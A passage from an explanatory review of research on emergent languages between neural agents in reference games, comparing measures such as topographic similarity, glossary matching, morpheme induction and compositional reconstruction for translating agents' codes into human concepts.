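| Pairs of handwritten digits | 1 | 66.2% | 0.628 |
| Photographs of objects | 20 | 65.4% | 0.805 |
| Photographs of objects | 1 | 92.2% | 0.426 |

Twenty targets gave higher mutual information on all three kinds of picture. Only the photographs showed the trade-off with accuracy, probably because a photograph contains many details that can identify it without naming the objects. For shapes and digits, the larger set also improved accuracy, so readable messages don't always reduce accuracy. But all of these concepts were joined by "and", so the experiments don't show whether sets help agents express "or" and "not".

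Carmeli and colleagues think that several targets are probably necessary for a compositional language but not sufficient, since Mu and Goodman's best mutual information was only 0.66. Several targets may not be necessary, though, because Kottur and colleagues got a compositional code from agents that described one object at a time, after restricting the alphabet and the describing agent's memory. But their task asked for two particular attributes, such as colour and shape, so it already divided the object into attributes that humans use.

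Set games also depend on human concepts, because the experimenters choose which objects belong together. If every set of targets were red triangles and blue circles, the best message would name that odd combination. These games show that agents can learn to name human concepts when the reward depends on it, but not that agents would arrive at the same concepts unaided. Carmeli and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a basic set of concepts. They leave it to future work to have agents discover such a set without supervision.

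Ben Zion and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which needs neither sets nor labels. In their reconstruction game, the student must produce the object rather than pick it from a line-up, and the loss is the squared distance between the student's answer and the original. The student's best answer is the average of the objects that share the message, so the teacher does best by giving similar objects the same message. In the four-object world, with colour and shape each coded as 0 or 1, a code that separates red from blue has an average loss of 0.25, while the code with the odd pairs has a loss of 0.5. This game therefore favours the sensible code, unlike the line-up game.

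Experiments with coloured shapes supported the theory. After reconstruction training, the objects that shared a message varied 48% less than in a random grouping, compared with 18% less after training with a line-up. But when the student had to choose among 41 candidates, agents trained on reconstruction were only 32% accurate, against 62% for agents trained to choose. Reconstruction also relies on objects with similar numbers having similar meanings, which is often untrue of raw pixels. Ben Zion and colleagues didn't test games with several targets, so their results don't show which remedy works better.

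Even in the concept game, agents may not learn every level of generality. In *Agents generalize to novel levels of abstraction by using adaptive linguistic strategies*, Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues (2025) used objects with three to five attributes and gave the teacher and student different examples. They trained some agents without the most specific concepts, such as "small blue circle", and others without the most general ones, such as "circle", then tested each group on the level it had missed. Across six datasets, accuracy was 82% to 96% on new specific concepts but only 63% to 84% on new general ones, where guessing would give 50%.

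For the general concepts, the teachers reused many messages from training, which could work because of the distractors they had trained with. When none of the distractors is a circle, a message that conveys only "circle" is enough to identify small blue circles, so a general message can arise even if the teacher never has to name a general concept. When the distractors are also small and blue, only the shape distinguishes the target. Denamganaï makes the related point that random distractors permit coarse messages, while distractors that differ from the target in a single detail force the teacher to convey that detail.

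### Topographic similarity

Unlike adjusted mutual information, topographic similarity, which Brighton and Kirby introduced in 2006, takes the internal structure of messages into account. Researchers usually compute the rank correlation between the distances separating pairs of meanings and the distances separating the corresponding messages, so a score of 1 means that the pairs with the most similar meanings also have the most similar messages.

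Suppose a means "red", d means "blue", b means "triangle" and c means "circle", and the teacher names the four objects "a b", "a c", "d b" and "d c". Objects that share a colour or shape are one change apart, and objects that share neither are two changes apart. The same is true of their messages, so the score is 1. If the teacher reverses one message, saying "c a" for the red circle, the score falls to 0.5, although every token still has the same meaning.

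A language can therefore score low even if people could read it. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), a study of codes shared by people and language models, names three features that can lower a compositional language's score: free word order, synonyms, and words with more than one meaning. All three are common in human languages, so the study measures them separately and reports them alongside topographic similarity.

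The score also depends on what counts as a similar concept. Mu and Goodman measured the distance between concepts both by their wording and by the objects they include. These two distances can differ greatly when concepts contain logical operators, since swapping "and" for "or" changes only one word but can triple the number of objects that fit. The set games scored higher than the single reference game, but we can't tell from that comparison alone which tokens, if any, mean "and" or "or".

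Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that tokens work like words. A teacher could name five sizes, from smallest to largest, "a a a a", "a a a b", "a a b b", "a b b b" and "b b b b". The further apart two sizes are, the more their messages differ, so the score is 1, but neither a nor b names a size. People could learn to read the size by counting the b's, but a token-by-token dictionary would be useless.

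Topographic similarity shows the same weakness on real codes. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) splits messages into their smallest meaningful pieces and counts the basic meanings each piece carries, which would be one in a fully compositional code. Most of the codes came close to this, but the count had no obvious relation to topographic similarity. In Ben Zion and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, the codes from the reconstruction game and the line-up game had almost identical topographic similarity, 0.365 and 0.360. Yet images that shared a message varied 64% less than randomly grouped images in the reconstruction game, and only 31% less in the line-up game.

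A high topographic similarity score may reflect agreement between the agents more than a connection to what they see. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) confirmed Bouchacourt and Baroni's finding that agents' internal representations grow more alike while drifting away from the images. It also found that topographic similarity was strongly related to how alike the agents' representations were.

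### Success on new concepts

Agents can generalise well with unreadable messages, so good generalisation isn't necessarily stronger evidence. Carmeli and colleagues showed this with a dataset they built, in which each object had five attributes, such as "circle, red, massive, classic, ceramic". The agents saw each object only as a QR code, a square pattern that encodes the five words. None of the combinations in the test had appeared in training, so the agents can't have memorised messages for them.

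The students found the right object 95.6% of the time, and adjusted mutual information was at its maximum of 1. But the best one-to-one match Carmeli and colleagues found between tokens and concepts scored only 0.17 out of 1. For example, the teacher described a ceramic object with tokens 37, 1, 32, 43 and 38. It described an otherwise identical leather object with tokens 13, 27, 25, 34 and 36, none of which were in the first message.

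The teacher had 20 targets in this game, so having too few targets doesn't explain the failure. The five attributes determined the whole QR code, so all 20 targets looked the same. They gave the teacher no more information than one target would have, and the results were almost identical with a single target. A set of targets can push a teacher towards a general concept only if the targets differ in other ways.

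## Can single tokens be matched to human concepts?

The simplest translation of an emergent language would be a glossary with one human concept for each token. Adjusted mutual information can't show whether such a glossary exists, as the QR-code experiment showed. In 2024, Carmeli and colleagues introduced Concept Best Matching, which finds the best glossary and scores how well it fits the teacher's messages.

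### Building a glossary

The method needs a set of test messages, each with the human phrase for what the teacher was describing. It links every token to every primitive concept and gives each link a weight, which is the number of times the token appeared in a message for a phrase containing that concept. Suppose again that the teacher calls the red triangle "a b", the red circle "a c", the blue triangle "d b" and the blue circle "d c". If it sends each message once, the weights are:

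| Token | red | blue | triangle | circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| d | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A glossary can use each token and each concept only once, which leaves 24 possible glossaries here. The best one has the highest total weight. It pairs a with "red", b with "triangle", c with "circle" and d with "blue", for a total of 8. With 50 concepts there are far too many glossaries to check one by one, but the Hungarian algorithm, which dates from 1955, finds the best one quickly. The score is then

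$$\frac{\sum_{(w,k)\in B} n(w,k)}{\sum_i \max(|m_i|,|l_i|)},$$

where $B$ is the best glossary, $n(w,k)$ is the weight between token $w$ and concept $k$, $|m_i|$ is the number of tokens in message $i$ and $|l_i|$ is the number of concepts in its phrase. The four messages have two tokens each and the phrases have two concepts each, so the denominator is 8 and the score is 1.

Now suppose the teacher calls the blue circle "d e" instead of "d c". "Circle" then has two tokens, c and e, but the glossary can match it to only one. The best total falls to 7 and the score to 0.88. Carmeli and colleagues call the leftover token a paraphrase.

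A token is ambiguous if it goes with more than one concept. Suppose the teacher keeps "a b" for the red triangle and "a c" for the red circle, but says "c b" for the blue triangle and "c d" for the blue circle. Then c means "circle" in "a c" and "blue" in the last two messages. This code also scores 0.88.

Finally, the teacher could drop d and call the blue triangle "b" and the blue circle "c". "Blue" is then an unmatched concept, meaning it has no token of its own, and the score is 0.75. A person could still learn this code in a minute, because an object is blue unless its message contains a. A student could pick the right object every time with any of these codes. The score therefore measures how well a one-to-one glossary fits the code, which isn't quite the same as how easily people could read it.

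### Longer phrases, worse matches

Carmeli and colleagues tried the measure on two sets of objects. One was a version of the coloured shapes in which position also mattered, with 17 concepts in all. The other, THING, has 100,000 artificial objects. Each object has five attributes, such as colour, size and material, and each attribute has ten possible values. The QR codes encoded the same kind of object, but in THING the agents receive a list of numbers that represents each attribute separately.

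Each round had 20 targets and 20 distractors, so guessing would score 50%. Some agents produced tokens with Gumbel-Softmax and others with quantisation, which rounds every number in a short vector to 0 or 1 and treats each pattern as a token. All the phrases combined concepts with a logical "and" (a "red triangle" is both red and a triangle), so the experiments didn't test "not" or "or".

| Objects | Concepts per phrase | Method | Accuracy | Matching score |
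|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 1 | Gumbel-Softmax | 84% | 0.62 |
| Shapes | 1 | Quantisation | 87% | 0.52 |
| Shapes | 4 | Gumbel-Softmax | 78% | 0.52 |
| Shapes | 4 | Quantisation | 83% | 0.55 |
| THING | 1 | Gumbel-Softmax | 86% | 0.38 |
| THING | 1 | Quantisation | 92% | 0.73 |
| THING | 4 | Gumbel-Softmax | 63% | 0.24 |
| THING | 4 | Quantisation | 77% | 0.23 |

The best score, 0.73, was for single concepts in THING. With the same method, the score fell to 0.23 for phrases of four concepts, and the rate of ambiguities rose from 25% to 69%. The scores for shapes changed much less.

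With Gumbel-Softmax, the teacher used only 18 different tokens for THING's 50 single concepts. More than half the concepts had no token of their own, but the student was still right 86% of the time. A teacher can do well with tokens much vaguer than the concepts it was trained on. Suppose one token covers red, blue and green, and the targets are red. A student that accepts all three colours gets every target right and wrongly accepts about two distractors in nine, for an accuracy of 89%.

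The opposite problem occurred in one experiment with shapes, where the teacher almost never used the same token twice. The channel allowed an enormous number of tokens, and 1,000 four-token messages contained 3,899 different tokens for 17 concepts. As a result, the matching score was close to zero, even though accuracy was 99%.

Scores for different sets of objects are hard to compare because the measure has no correction for chance. Suppose a code's tokens had nothing to do with the concepts, but there were as many tokens as concepts, all equally common, and messages were as long as the phrases. Its score would be roughly the number of concepts per phrase divided by the total number of concepts, or 0.08 for the four-concept phrases in THING and 0.24 for those in the shapes data. Searching for the best glossary would raise the score further, because some tokens and concepts coincide by chance.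 Carmeli and colleagues saw this effect in small samples: batches of 100 messages scored higher than larger collections, and scores stabilized only above about 500. So 0.23 on THING is better than chance, but not by a lot, and 0.52 on shapes is less impressive than it seems.

### Pieces longer than a token

A low score could also mean that the method analyzes pieces of the wrong size. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Brendon Boldt and David Mortensen, 2025) presents CSAR, an algorithm that instead searches for morphemes, the smallest pieces of a language that carry meaning, such as "un" and "happy" in "unhappy". CSAR stands for count, select, ablate (remove), repeat.

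CSAR starts from messages paired with sets of basic meanings, such as {red, triangle}. Any run of neighbouring tokens is a candidate form, and any subset of the meanings is a candidate meaning. The algorithm counts how often each form occurs with each meaning and computes the mutual information between them:

$$I(F;M)=\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $x$ records whether the form is present in a message, and $y$ records whether the meaning is. In the four-message code above, a and "red" are each present half the time and always together, so their mutual information is 1 bit. Token a also occurs once with "triangle", so that pair has a weight of 1 in the table. But "triangle" is equally common with and without a, so their mutual information is 0. Mutual information is therefore a better guide than a raw count, which favours common tokens and common concepts.

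The algorithm adds the pair with the highest value to the dictionary and deletes its form and meaning from every record that contains both. Then it recounts what is left and selects the next pair. The deletion helps prevent false matches when concepts tend to occur together. If most red objects are triangles, for example, the token for "red" will often occur with "triangle" as well. Once the algorithm has paired that token with "red" and removed both from a record, that record no longer counts as evidence that the token means "triangle".

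Nobody knows the true morphemes of an emergent language, so Boldt and Mortensen tested CSAR on artificial languages they generated from known dictionaries. They made the task harder with features such as synonyms, meaningless extra tokens and shuffled word order. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of proposed entries that are right with the share of true entries found, and is 1 for a perfect dictionary. CSAR scored 0.79 when only identical entries counted and 0.90 with partial credit. Two established methods for aligning words in translated texts both scored about 0.38 for identical entries and 0.72 to 0.73 with partial credit. In most of CSAR's errors, an entry had a token or a meaning too many or too few. CSAR did worst with small samples, forms that shared tokens, and languages that weren't compositional.

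It also found sensible units in human languages. From English words split into letters, it recovered "re" as a prefix and "ed" as a past-tense ending. From photograph captions paired with lists of the objects in each photograph, it learned that "bike" and "bicycle" both mean a bicycle, that "stop sign" is one unit, and that "skier" means a person plus skis. Entries further down the list were less precise, including one that translates "sink" as "toothbrush". Toothbrushes often appear near sinks, and an algorithm that uses only co-occurrence can't rule that translation out.

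Boldt and Mortensen then applied CSAR to five emergent languages. In two of them, the teacher received an object's attributes directly as numbers. The other three came from Mu and Goodman's games with coloured shapes.

| Language | Dictionary entries | Tokens per form | Synonymy (bits) | Polysemy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four attributes, four values each | 223 | 3.07 | 1.52 | 0.58 |
| Eight yes-or-no attributes | 156 | 2.08 | 1.91 | 0.62 |
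| Shapes, single reference game | 1,124 | 1.76 | 2.99 | 1.64 |
| Shapes, set reference game | 396 | 1.54 | 1.43 | 0.74 |
| Shapes, concept game | 351 | 1.89 | 1.04 | 0.95 |

Synonymy is the uncertainty about which form the teacher will use for a meaning, and polysemy is the uncertainty about which meaning a form has. A meaning with two equally common forms has a synonymy of 1 bit, and one with eight has 3 bits. By this measure, the shapes languages range from about two forms per meaning in the concept game to about eight in the single reference game. Many forms were longer than one token, so a token isn't necessarily a word.

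Synonymy was higher than polysemy in all five languages. Boldt and Mortensen attribute this to training, which penalizes ambiguous messages because they lead to mistakes, but doesn't penalize having several ways to say the same thing. But some of the synonymy may come from CSAR itself. If it sometimes adds a token to a form or leaves one out, as it did with the artificial languages, one word will look like two.

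Even the most orderly of these languages would be hard to learn. The shapes games have only 14 basic meanings (six colours, five shapes and three logical operators), yet the dictionary for the concept game has 351 entries, some of which combine "not" or "or" with a colour. Token 32 has separate entries as "circle", "rectangle" and "triangle". It may mean only that the shape matters, with other tokens specifying which shape, but the dictionary alone isn't enough to confirm this.

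One way to test a dictionary is to write messages with it and see what the student does. *Speaking Your Language* (Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues, 2024), which inspired CSAR, did this with a game about position. The teacher saw five neighbouring numbers from a longer sequence, one of them hidden, and had to tell the student which number was missing. Trained agents succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers built a dictionary by measuring which pieces of messages went with which numbers and positions, then used parts of it to write messages themselves. The student understood these more than 78% of the time.

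The dictionary worked partly because it wasn't limited to single tokens. Some entries were whole messages that stood for a position, such as second from the start. Others were parts of messages that identified a neighbouring number or gave its place relative to the target. Lipinski and colleagues concluded that the agents used both compositional and non-compositional messages, so a translator who assumed only one kind would have missed part of the language.

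### Meaning spread across the message

Some codes may contain no words, not even words that span several tokens. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, Capone (2026) trained a teacher that saw a few examples of a rule for changing a grid of coloured cells, such as rotating the grid or swapping two colours. The teacher sent a student eight tokens from an alphabet of 32, and the student had to apply the rule to a new grid. The test used three-step rules whose overall effect had never come up in training.

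The student got the whole grid right in 19.1% of these tests when the teacher learned from the student's detailed errors, and in 15.8% when the teacher learned only from whether the student had succeeded. The result was about the same, 19.2%, when the channel carried vectors instead of tokens. On combinations of two steps, replacing the message with one meant for another grid cut the share of correct cells from 87% to 35%, so the student was relying on the message.

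The agents could therefore combine steps to some extent, but not by joining together a word for each step. The message for a two-step rule contained the teacher's usual name for one of the steps in only 2% to 4% of cases, compared with about 1% by chance. Capone concluded that the codes "compose by some other route".

The code that developed from detailed errors also rarely used exactly the same message twice for the same rule. In a test with 239 families of rules, looking for an exact match in a list of earlier messages identified the right family 22% of the time, while finding the most similar earlier message did so 42% of the time. The meaning seems to be spread across a range of similar messages, so a glossary of fixed tokens would miss most of it.

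Human languages don't always use a separate word or word part for each meaning either. The "s" in "walks" marks both the present tense and a singular subject. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) found that emergent languages also tend to fuse grammatical attributes this way, which would count as a defect if each token were expected to match one concept.

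Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, looked for rules tied to positions in the message. ASRD groups messages by one attribute of the picture, such as the shape on the left, and checks whether any position holds the same token throughout a group. It then discards positions that hold the same token across all groups.

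They applied ASRD to pictures of two shapes in different arrangements. In one set of agents, seven of the ten message positions never changed. The other three carried some information about the shapes, but ASRD detected none about their arrangement. When the two shapes were different but both solid, all three positions held token 10, so the agents had a message for "two different solid shapes" but no separate word for "solid".

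This is weak evidence about successful codes, because agents trained on these pictures picked the right one only 24% to 36% of the time. A second set of agents, trained on photographs, was about 95% accurate, but Vanderplaetse and colleagues judged their messages to be largely holistic, with no parts that could be read separately. ASRD also requires a token to stay the same across a whole group of messages, so a single synonym could prevent it from detecting a rule.

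### Teaching the words first

If agents don't develop words that match concepts one-to-one by themselves, training can push them towards doing so. In Composition through Decomposition, a method Carmeli and colleagues presented in 2025, agents first learn a token for each single concept, then use those tokens to describe combinations.

The teacher's tokens come from a codebook, a fixed-size list of vectors that are adjusted during training. In the first step, the teacher sees 20 objects that share one concept, such as "blue". It averages their vectors and sends the codebook entry nearest to the average. Training rewards correct choices by the student and pulls the codebook entries and the teacher's vectors towards each other. In the second step, the objects share a phrase, such as "blue triangle", and the teacher sends the two entries nearest to the average. It sends five entries for a phrase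 of five concepts, and the order of the entries has no meaning.

The test used phrases that hadn't appeared in training, again with one target among 21 candidates. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the matching score.

| Objects | Second step only | First step only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| THING | 25%, 0.25 | 100%, 1.00 | 100%, 1.00 |
| Coloured shapes | 26%, 0.47 | 81%, 1.00 | 99%, 1.00 |
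| Pairs of handwritten digits | 41%, 0.58 | 89%, 0.96 | 81%, 0.95 |
| QR codes | 98%, 0.17 | 48%, 0.52 | 95%, 0.17 |

On THING, agents that had learned only single concepts could describe objects with five attributes perfectly, without practice at combining words. Agents that skipped learning single concepts reached only 25% accuracy and a matching score of 0.25. The result for coloured shapes is arguably more impressive, because those agents worked from pictures and their tokens still matched the concepts perfectly.

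Photographs were harder for the agents. With both steps, they reached 65% accuracy and a matching score of 0.64, barely better than the 63% and 0.58 without the first step. Agents that used quantisation instead of a codebook had a higher matching score, 0.75, at almost the same accuracy. Carmeli and colleagues attribute the weaker result partly to the difference between the photographs used in the two steps. Those in the first step showed one object, while those in the second showed several and looked very different.

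### How much of the match did the designers supply?

The first step on THING used 50 concepts, 50 tokens and one token per message, and every round was about a single concept. If two concepts shared a token, the student would sometimes pick the wrong object, so only a code with a separate token for each concept could always succeed. Perfect accuracy therefore almost guaranteed a perfect match between tokens and concepts. The agents had to learn to recognise each concept and agree on a token for it, but the designers had already chosen which concepts to name.

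The designers also supplied the grammar. The teacher always sends an unordered set of tokens, with exactly as many tokens as the phrase has concepts, so the agents couldn't have developed a word order, a word for "and", or a code like the one above that leaves out "blue".

Still, nobody told the agents that the vector for a small blue triangle should lie nearest to the codebook entries for "small", "blue" and "triangle". The teacher picks the right entries without further training, which is a real finding. This is easier in THING because the numbers for each attribute are already separate, which isn't true of the coloured shapes.

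The matching score also depends on vocabulary size. When Carmeli and colleagues gave agents more tokens than they needed for ten handwritten digits, accuracy stayed at about 100%, but the matching score dropped from 1.00 with 10 tokens to 0.84 with 15 and 0.67 with 20. Their codebook moves neglected entries to places where the teacher will use them, so spare tokens become synonyms. With a simpler codebook that leaves neglected entries alone, 20 tokens gave a perfect match because ten of them went unused. But with 15 tokens, the teacher used only four, and accuracy fell to 34%. Accuracy and the matching score also depended on message length. Both peaked when messages were exactly as long as the phrases and fell when messages were longer.

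Carmeli and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They list as limitations that someone must sort the objects by concept, fix the vocabulary size in advance, and tell the teacher how long its messages should be. The teacher also can't repeat a token, so it can't describe the number 11 as two ones. And it sends the student the codebook vectors themselves, whereas a human word is more like an entry number that the listener has to look up. They suggest sending the numbers instead, which would require the student to have its own copy of the codebook.

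This makes the method better suited to building a readable language than to translating an existing one, whose vocabulary is already fixed. Even when designers choose the vocabulary, its match with human concepts may not last if the task rewards something else. In a version of the game with 20 targets and 20 distractors, agents learned single concepts from QR codes quite well, with a matching score of 0.89. After this first step, they could also combine the concepts a little, with a score of 0.52 and an accuracy of 48%. Further training on whole phrases raised their accuracy to 95% but cut the matching score to 0.17, as the agents replaced words that people could have understood with a code that worked better.

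## Can a teacher's message for a new concept be built from its simpler messages?

Carmeli and colleagues looked for glossaries, which require a code to have words. In 2021, Mu and Goodman tried a method that works with whole messages instead. Their method, Approximate Compositional Reconstruction (ACRe), is adapted from an earlier measure of how compositional a code is. If a teacher has one message for "red" and another for "triangle", some procedure might turn those two into the teacher's message for "red and triangle". A procedure that also worked for new combinations would do the job of the English word "and", even if no token in the code means "and" and nobody can say which tokens mean "red".

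### Tree Reconstruction Error

*Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) introduced the earlier measure, Tree Reconstruction Error (TRE). It requires a known breakdown of every object into primitive concepts, such as "red" and "triangle". A search then assigns each primitive a made-up message, so that combining these messages by some rule comes as close as possible to the teacher's actual messages. TRE is the average mismatch that remains. The "tree" is the branching diagram of an object's parts.

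$$\hat f(i)=\eta_i,\qquad \hat f(\langle d,d'\rangle)=\hat f(d)*\hat f(d'),\qquad \mathrm{TRE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\delta\big(f(x_j),\hat f(d_j)\big)$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the real message for object $x_j$, $d_j$ is the object's breakdown, $\eta_i$ is the invented message for primitive $i$, $*$ is the rule for combining messages, and $\delta$ is the distance between two messages.

Suppose messages are single numbers and the rule is addition. The teacher sends 5 for a red triangle, 3 for a red circle, 4 for a blue triangle and 2 for a blue circle. Assigning 3 to "red", 2 to "blue", 2 to "triangle" and 0 to "circle" reproduces all four messages, so TRE is 0. If the teacher sends 6 for the blue circle instead, no assignment reproduces all four. The best assignments are off by a total of 4 across the four objects, an average of 1, so TRE is 1.

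Addition can't handle messages about two objects, because it ignores order. "Green square, blue triangle" and "green triangle, blue square" have the same four parts, so they would get the same message. For a game with two objects, Andreas used a rule that could move tokens to other positions but couldn't replace them.

The experiment with that game used 100 pairs of agents, each starting from different random weights. Codes with a lower TRE tended to lose less reward when the agents moved from familiar objects to new ones (a correlation of 0.50). But they also tended to earn less reward overall (a correlation of 0.57), largely because some of the worst codes are very easy to reconstruct. For example, a teacher that sends the same message whatever it sees has a perfectly predictable code. A low TRE also wasn't necessary for success with new objects. A code with a TRE of 4.30 earned a reward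 of 0.61 on them, and one with a TRE of 2.96 earned 0.59.

The choice of rule causes another problem. Andreas proved that if the rule can be any function, and no two objects have the same breakdown, there is always a rule that brings TRE to zero. It lists the right message for each combination of parts. *From compositional to systematic semantics* proves something similar about human languages. If nothing restricts the functions involved, the meaning of a sentence can be made a function of meanings assigned to its letters.

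Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, wrote nine artificial codes for coloured shapes and scored them with seven measures. With a simple rule, TRE was the only measure that rated every code with a more complicated structure as highly compositional, including one in which a circle was "not box". But when they used a small neural network as the rule, it fitted even the random codes well, so a low TRE was no longer evidence that a code was compositional.

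### What ACRe changed

ACRe's combining rules are also neural networks, so a good fit to the messages they learned from would prove little. Mu and Goodman therefore left some concepts out when fitting ACRe and tested it on those.

They also replaced TRE's made-up messages with real ones from the teacher. TRE has to make up a message for "red" because the teacher in Andreas's game never has a reason to say just "red". In the set games, the teacher does have a message for "red", and ACRe starts from that.

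TRE can also invent impossible messages, with a fraction of a token in each position. ACRe takes in messages and puts out messages, so its output can always be sent to the student to test whether the student picks the right pictures. TRE doesn't include this test. A teacher that always sent the same message would get a perfect TRE score but fail it, since its student could only guess.

### From "red" to "red and triangle"

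After the agents have finished training, ACRe has the teacher keep playing while the researchers record each message and the formula for its concept, such as "red and triangle". The code that Mu and Goodman released collects 200,000 messages by default, or about 640 for each of the 312 concepts if they are spread evenly. The researchers need more than one message per concept because the teacher varies its wording. In the concept game, one teacher usually sent "d e e e e" for red triangles but sometimes sent "e d e e e".

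Next, eleven small language models learn to imitate the teacher's messages for the primitive concepts, with one model for each colour and each shape. The model for "red" trains only on the teacher's messages for "red". It learns how likely each token is to come next, and can then generate messages in roughly the proportions the teacher uses.

The last step is to train one network for each of the operators "and", "or" and "not". In Mu and Goodman's illustration, the teacher's message for "red and triangle" is "b c a". The model for "red" generates the message "a a b", and the model for "triangle" generates "c b b". The "and" network takes these two messages, with a separator between them, and assigns a probability to every message that might express the combination. Training adjusts this network to make "b c a" more probable, while the models for "red" and "triangle" stay fixed. The same network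 also trains on other combinations, such as "blue and circle" and "white and square", always with the teacher's real message as the target. The "not" network takes only one message.

The full model is recursive, meaning that its definition for a complex concept refers back to its definition for simpler ones:

$$\hat p(m\mid c)=\begin{cases}\hat p_c(m) & \text{if } c \text{ is primitive}\\[4pt] \mathbb{E}_{\hat m_i\sim \hat p(\cdot\mid c_i)}\big[\hat p_\omega(m\mid \hat m_1,\dots,\hat m_n)\big] & \text{if } c=\omega(c_1,\dots,c_n)\end{cases}$$

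The left-hand side is the probability that ACRe assigns to message $m$ for concept $c$. For a primitive, this probability comes directly from that primitive's language model. For a concept made by applying an operator $\omega$ to parts $c_1$ to $c_n$, it is the average of the operator network's outputs over the parts' possible messages.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model for "red" generates "a a b" 80% of the time and "a b b" the other 20%, while the model for "triangle" always generates "c b b". The "and" network gives "b c a" a probability of 0.9 given "a a b" and "c b b", but only 0.4 given "a b b" and "c b b". ACRe's probability of "b c a" for "red and triangle" is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. In practice, ACRe draws one message for each part and then draws a message for the whole, rather than adding up every possibility.

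For "red and not triangle", the "triangle" model generates a message, the "not" network converts it, and the "and" network combines the result with a message for "red". The "not" network therefore has to finish training before the "and" network starts. Mu and Goodman pointed out that training in this order fails when an operator applies to its own output, as in "red or (blue or triangle)", because the "or" network would already have to be trained before its own training could start. They suggested training everything together in such cases but left that to future work.

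The method doesn't require a token for "and", or require the message for "red" to reappear inside the message for "red and triangle". This is sensible because the code's grammar might not resemble that of any human language. But the networks could also memorise, so the evidence has to come from concepts that ACRe wasn't trained on.

### Testing the reconstructions

Mu and Goodman held out a fifth of the concepts that use "and" or "or", about 58 of 290. That left roughly 116 combinations for learning each operator.

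The concepts were new to ACRe but not to the agents, which had trained on all 312. The teacher and student already had a way to say "green and triangle", for example, and ACRe had to work it out from other messages. The agents' training is why real messages score higher here than they did for unseen concepts in the concept game, where accuracy was 75%.

One test used BLEU scores to measure how much the reconstructions overlapped with the teacher's real messages. BLEU-1 counts only matching single tokens, while BLEU-4 also counts matching pairs, triples and runs of four. If the teacher sends "d e e e e" and ACRe predicts "e d e e e", BLEU-1 is 100 because both messages contain the same tokens, but BLEU-4 is 71 because some of the runs differ.

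In the other test, the student received the reconstruction and pictures to sort into targets and distractors. The table shows the results of both tests on the held-out concepts, averaged over five training runs.

| Game | Message sent | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set reference | Teacher's real message | 100 | 100 | 86% |
| Set reference | ACRe's reconstruction | 91 | 52 | 65% |
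| Set reference | Real message for the closest concept | 88 | 38 | 56% |
| Set reference | Real message for a random concept | 73 | 24 | 50% |
| Concept | Teacher's real message | 100 | 100 | 84% |
| Concept | ACRe's reconstruction | 87 | 59 | 70% |
| Concept | Real message for the closest concept | 76 | 38 | 56% |
| Concept | Real message for a random concept | 56 | 20 | 50% |

A student that guesses gets 10 of 20 pictures right on average. A student with a reconstructed message gets 13 right in the set reference game and 14 in the concept game, while a student with a real message gets about 17 in either game. In the set reference game, real messages raised accuracy 36 points above chance and reconstructions raised it 15 points, or 42% as much. In the concept game, the gains were 34 and 20 points, so reconstructions recovered 59%. Mu and Goodman write that the gap between reconstructions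 and real messages is 16 to 20 points, but in their table it is 21 points for the set reference game and 14 for the concept game.

ACRe beat the closest known message in both games by more than chance variation would explain, so it learned something about how the agents express combinations. It is less certain that the concept game's code is easier to reconstruct, because accuracy differed by only 5 points between the games and varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points.

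Token overlap with the teacher's real messages was a poor guide to the student's accuracy. In the set reference game, ACRe's messages scored 91 on BLEU-1, which measures this overlap. The closest concept's messages scored 88, but the student was 9 points less accurate with them. A random message scored 73 and was useless to the student.

The closest-concept baseline is also easier to beat than it sounds, because "closest" refers to the wording of the formula. "Red and triangle" and "blue and triangle" differ by only one word, but no object fits both. The message for plain "red" might be a much better substitute. If a student understood it perfectly, and the distractors were an even mix of the other 29 kinds of object, the student would accept every red triangle and wrongly accept only 4 in 29 distractors, for an accuracy of 93%. Real students make more mistakes, and the actual distractors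 may have been harder, but a baseline that repeated the message for one of the parts might still have come close to ACRe or even beaten it. Beating the closest-concept baseline therefore shows that ACRe's messages convey some of the right meaning, but not that they convey both parts of the concept.

### Where the rest of the accuracy went

Even the teacher's real messages only get the student to 86% or 84% accuracy, so some accuracy is lost before ACRe is used. Mu and Goodman trained other students on the true formulas for the concepts instead of a teacher's messages, and those students reached 99.8%. Since a student with an exact description can sort the pictures almost perfectly, most of the missing 14 to 16 points must be lost as the teacher works out the concept from examples, fits it into five tokens, and settles with the student on what the tokens mean. Measured against the formulas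 instead of the real messages, ACRe recovered only about 30% of the above-chance accuracy in the set reference game and 40% in the concept game.

This comparison is inexact because the formula for a concept is always right and never changes, while a teacher's message depends on which examples the teacher happened to see, and those may fit more than one concept. Students trained on formulas also had a finished language to learn, whereas the others learned from a teacher that was changing its code as it trained. So 99.8% shows how well a student can do with perfect information, but a perfect reconstruction of the teacher's code would score close to 86% or 84%.

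The losses below that level could be due to the code or to ACRe. Mu and Goodman acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether ACRe had missed the right rule or the language lacked one. Their results for the concepts that ACRe trained on help a little:

| Game | Concepts | Real message | Reconstruction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set reference | Used to train ACRe | 91% | 81% | 10 points |
| Set reference | Held out | 86% | 65% | 21 points |
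| Concept | Used to train ACRe | 88% | 82% | 6 points |
| Concept | Held out | 84% | 70% | 14 points |

The losses on the training concepts suggest that ACRe imitates the teacher imperfectly even when its training included the answer. A language without rules doesn't easily explain these losses, because a flexible network could have memorised the messages for those concepts one by one. But the teacher's code may be partly responsible too. If the teacher sometimes sends the same message for "red" and "white", the "and" network can't distinguish them, however good it is.

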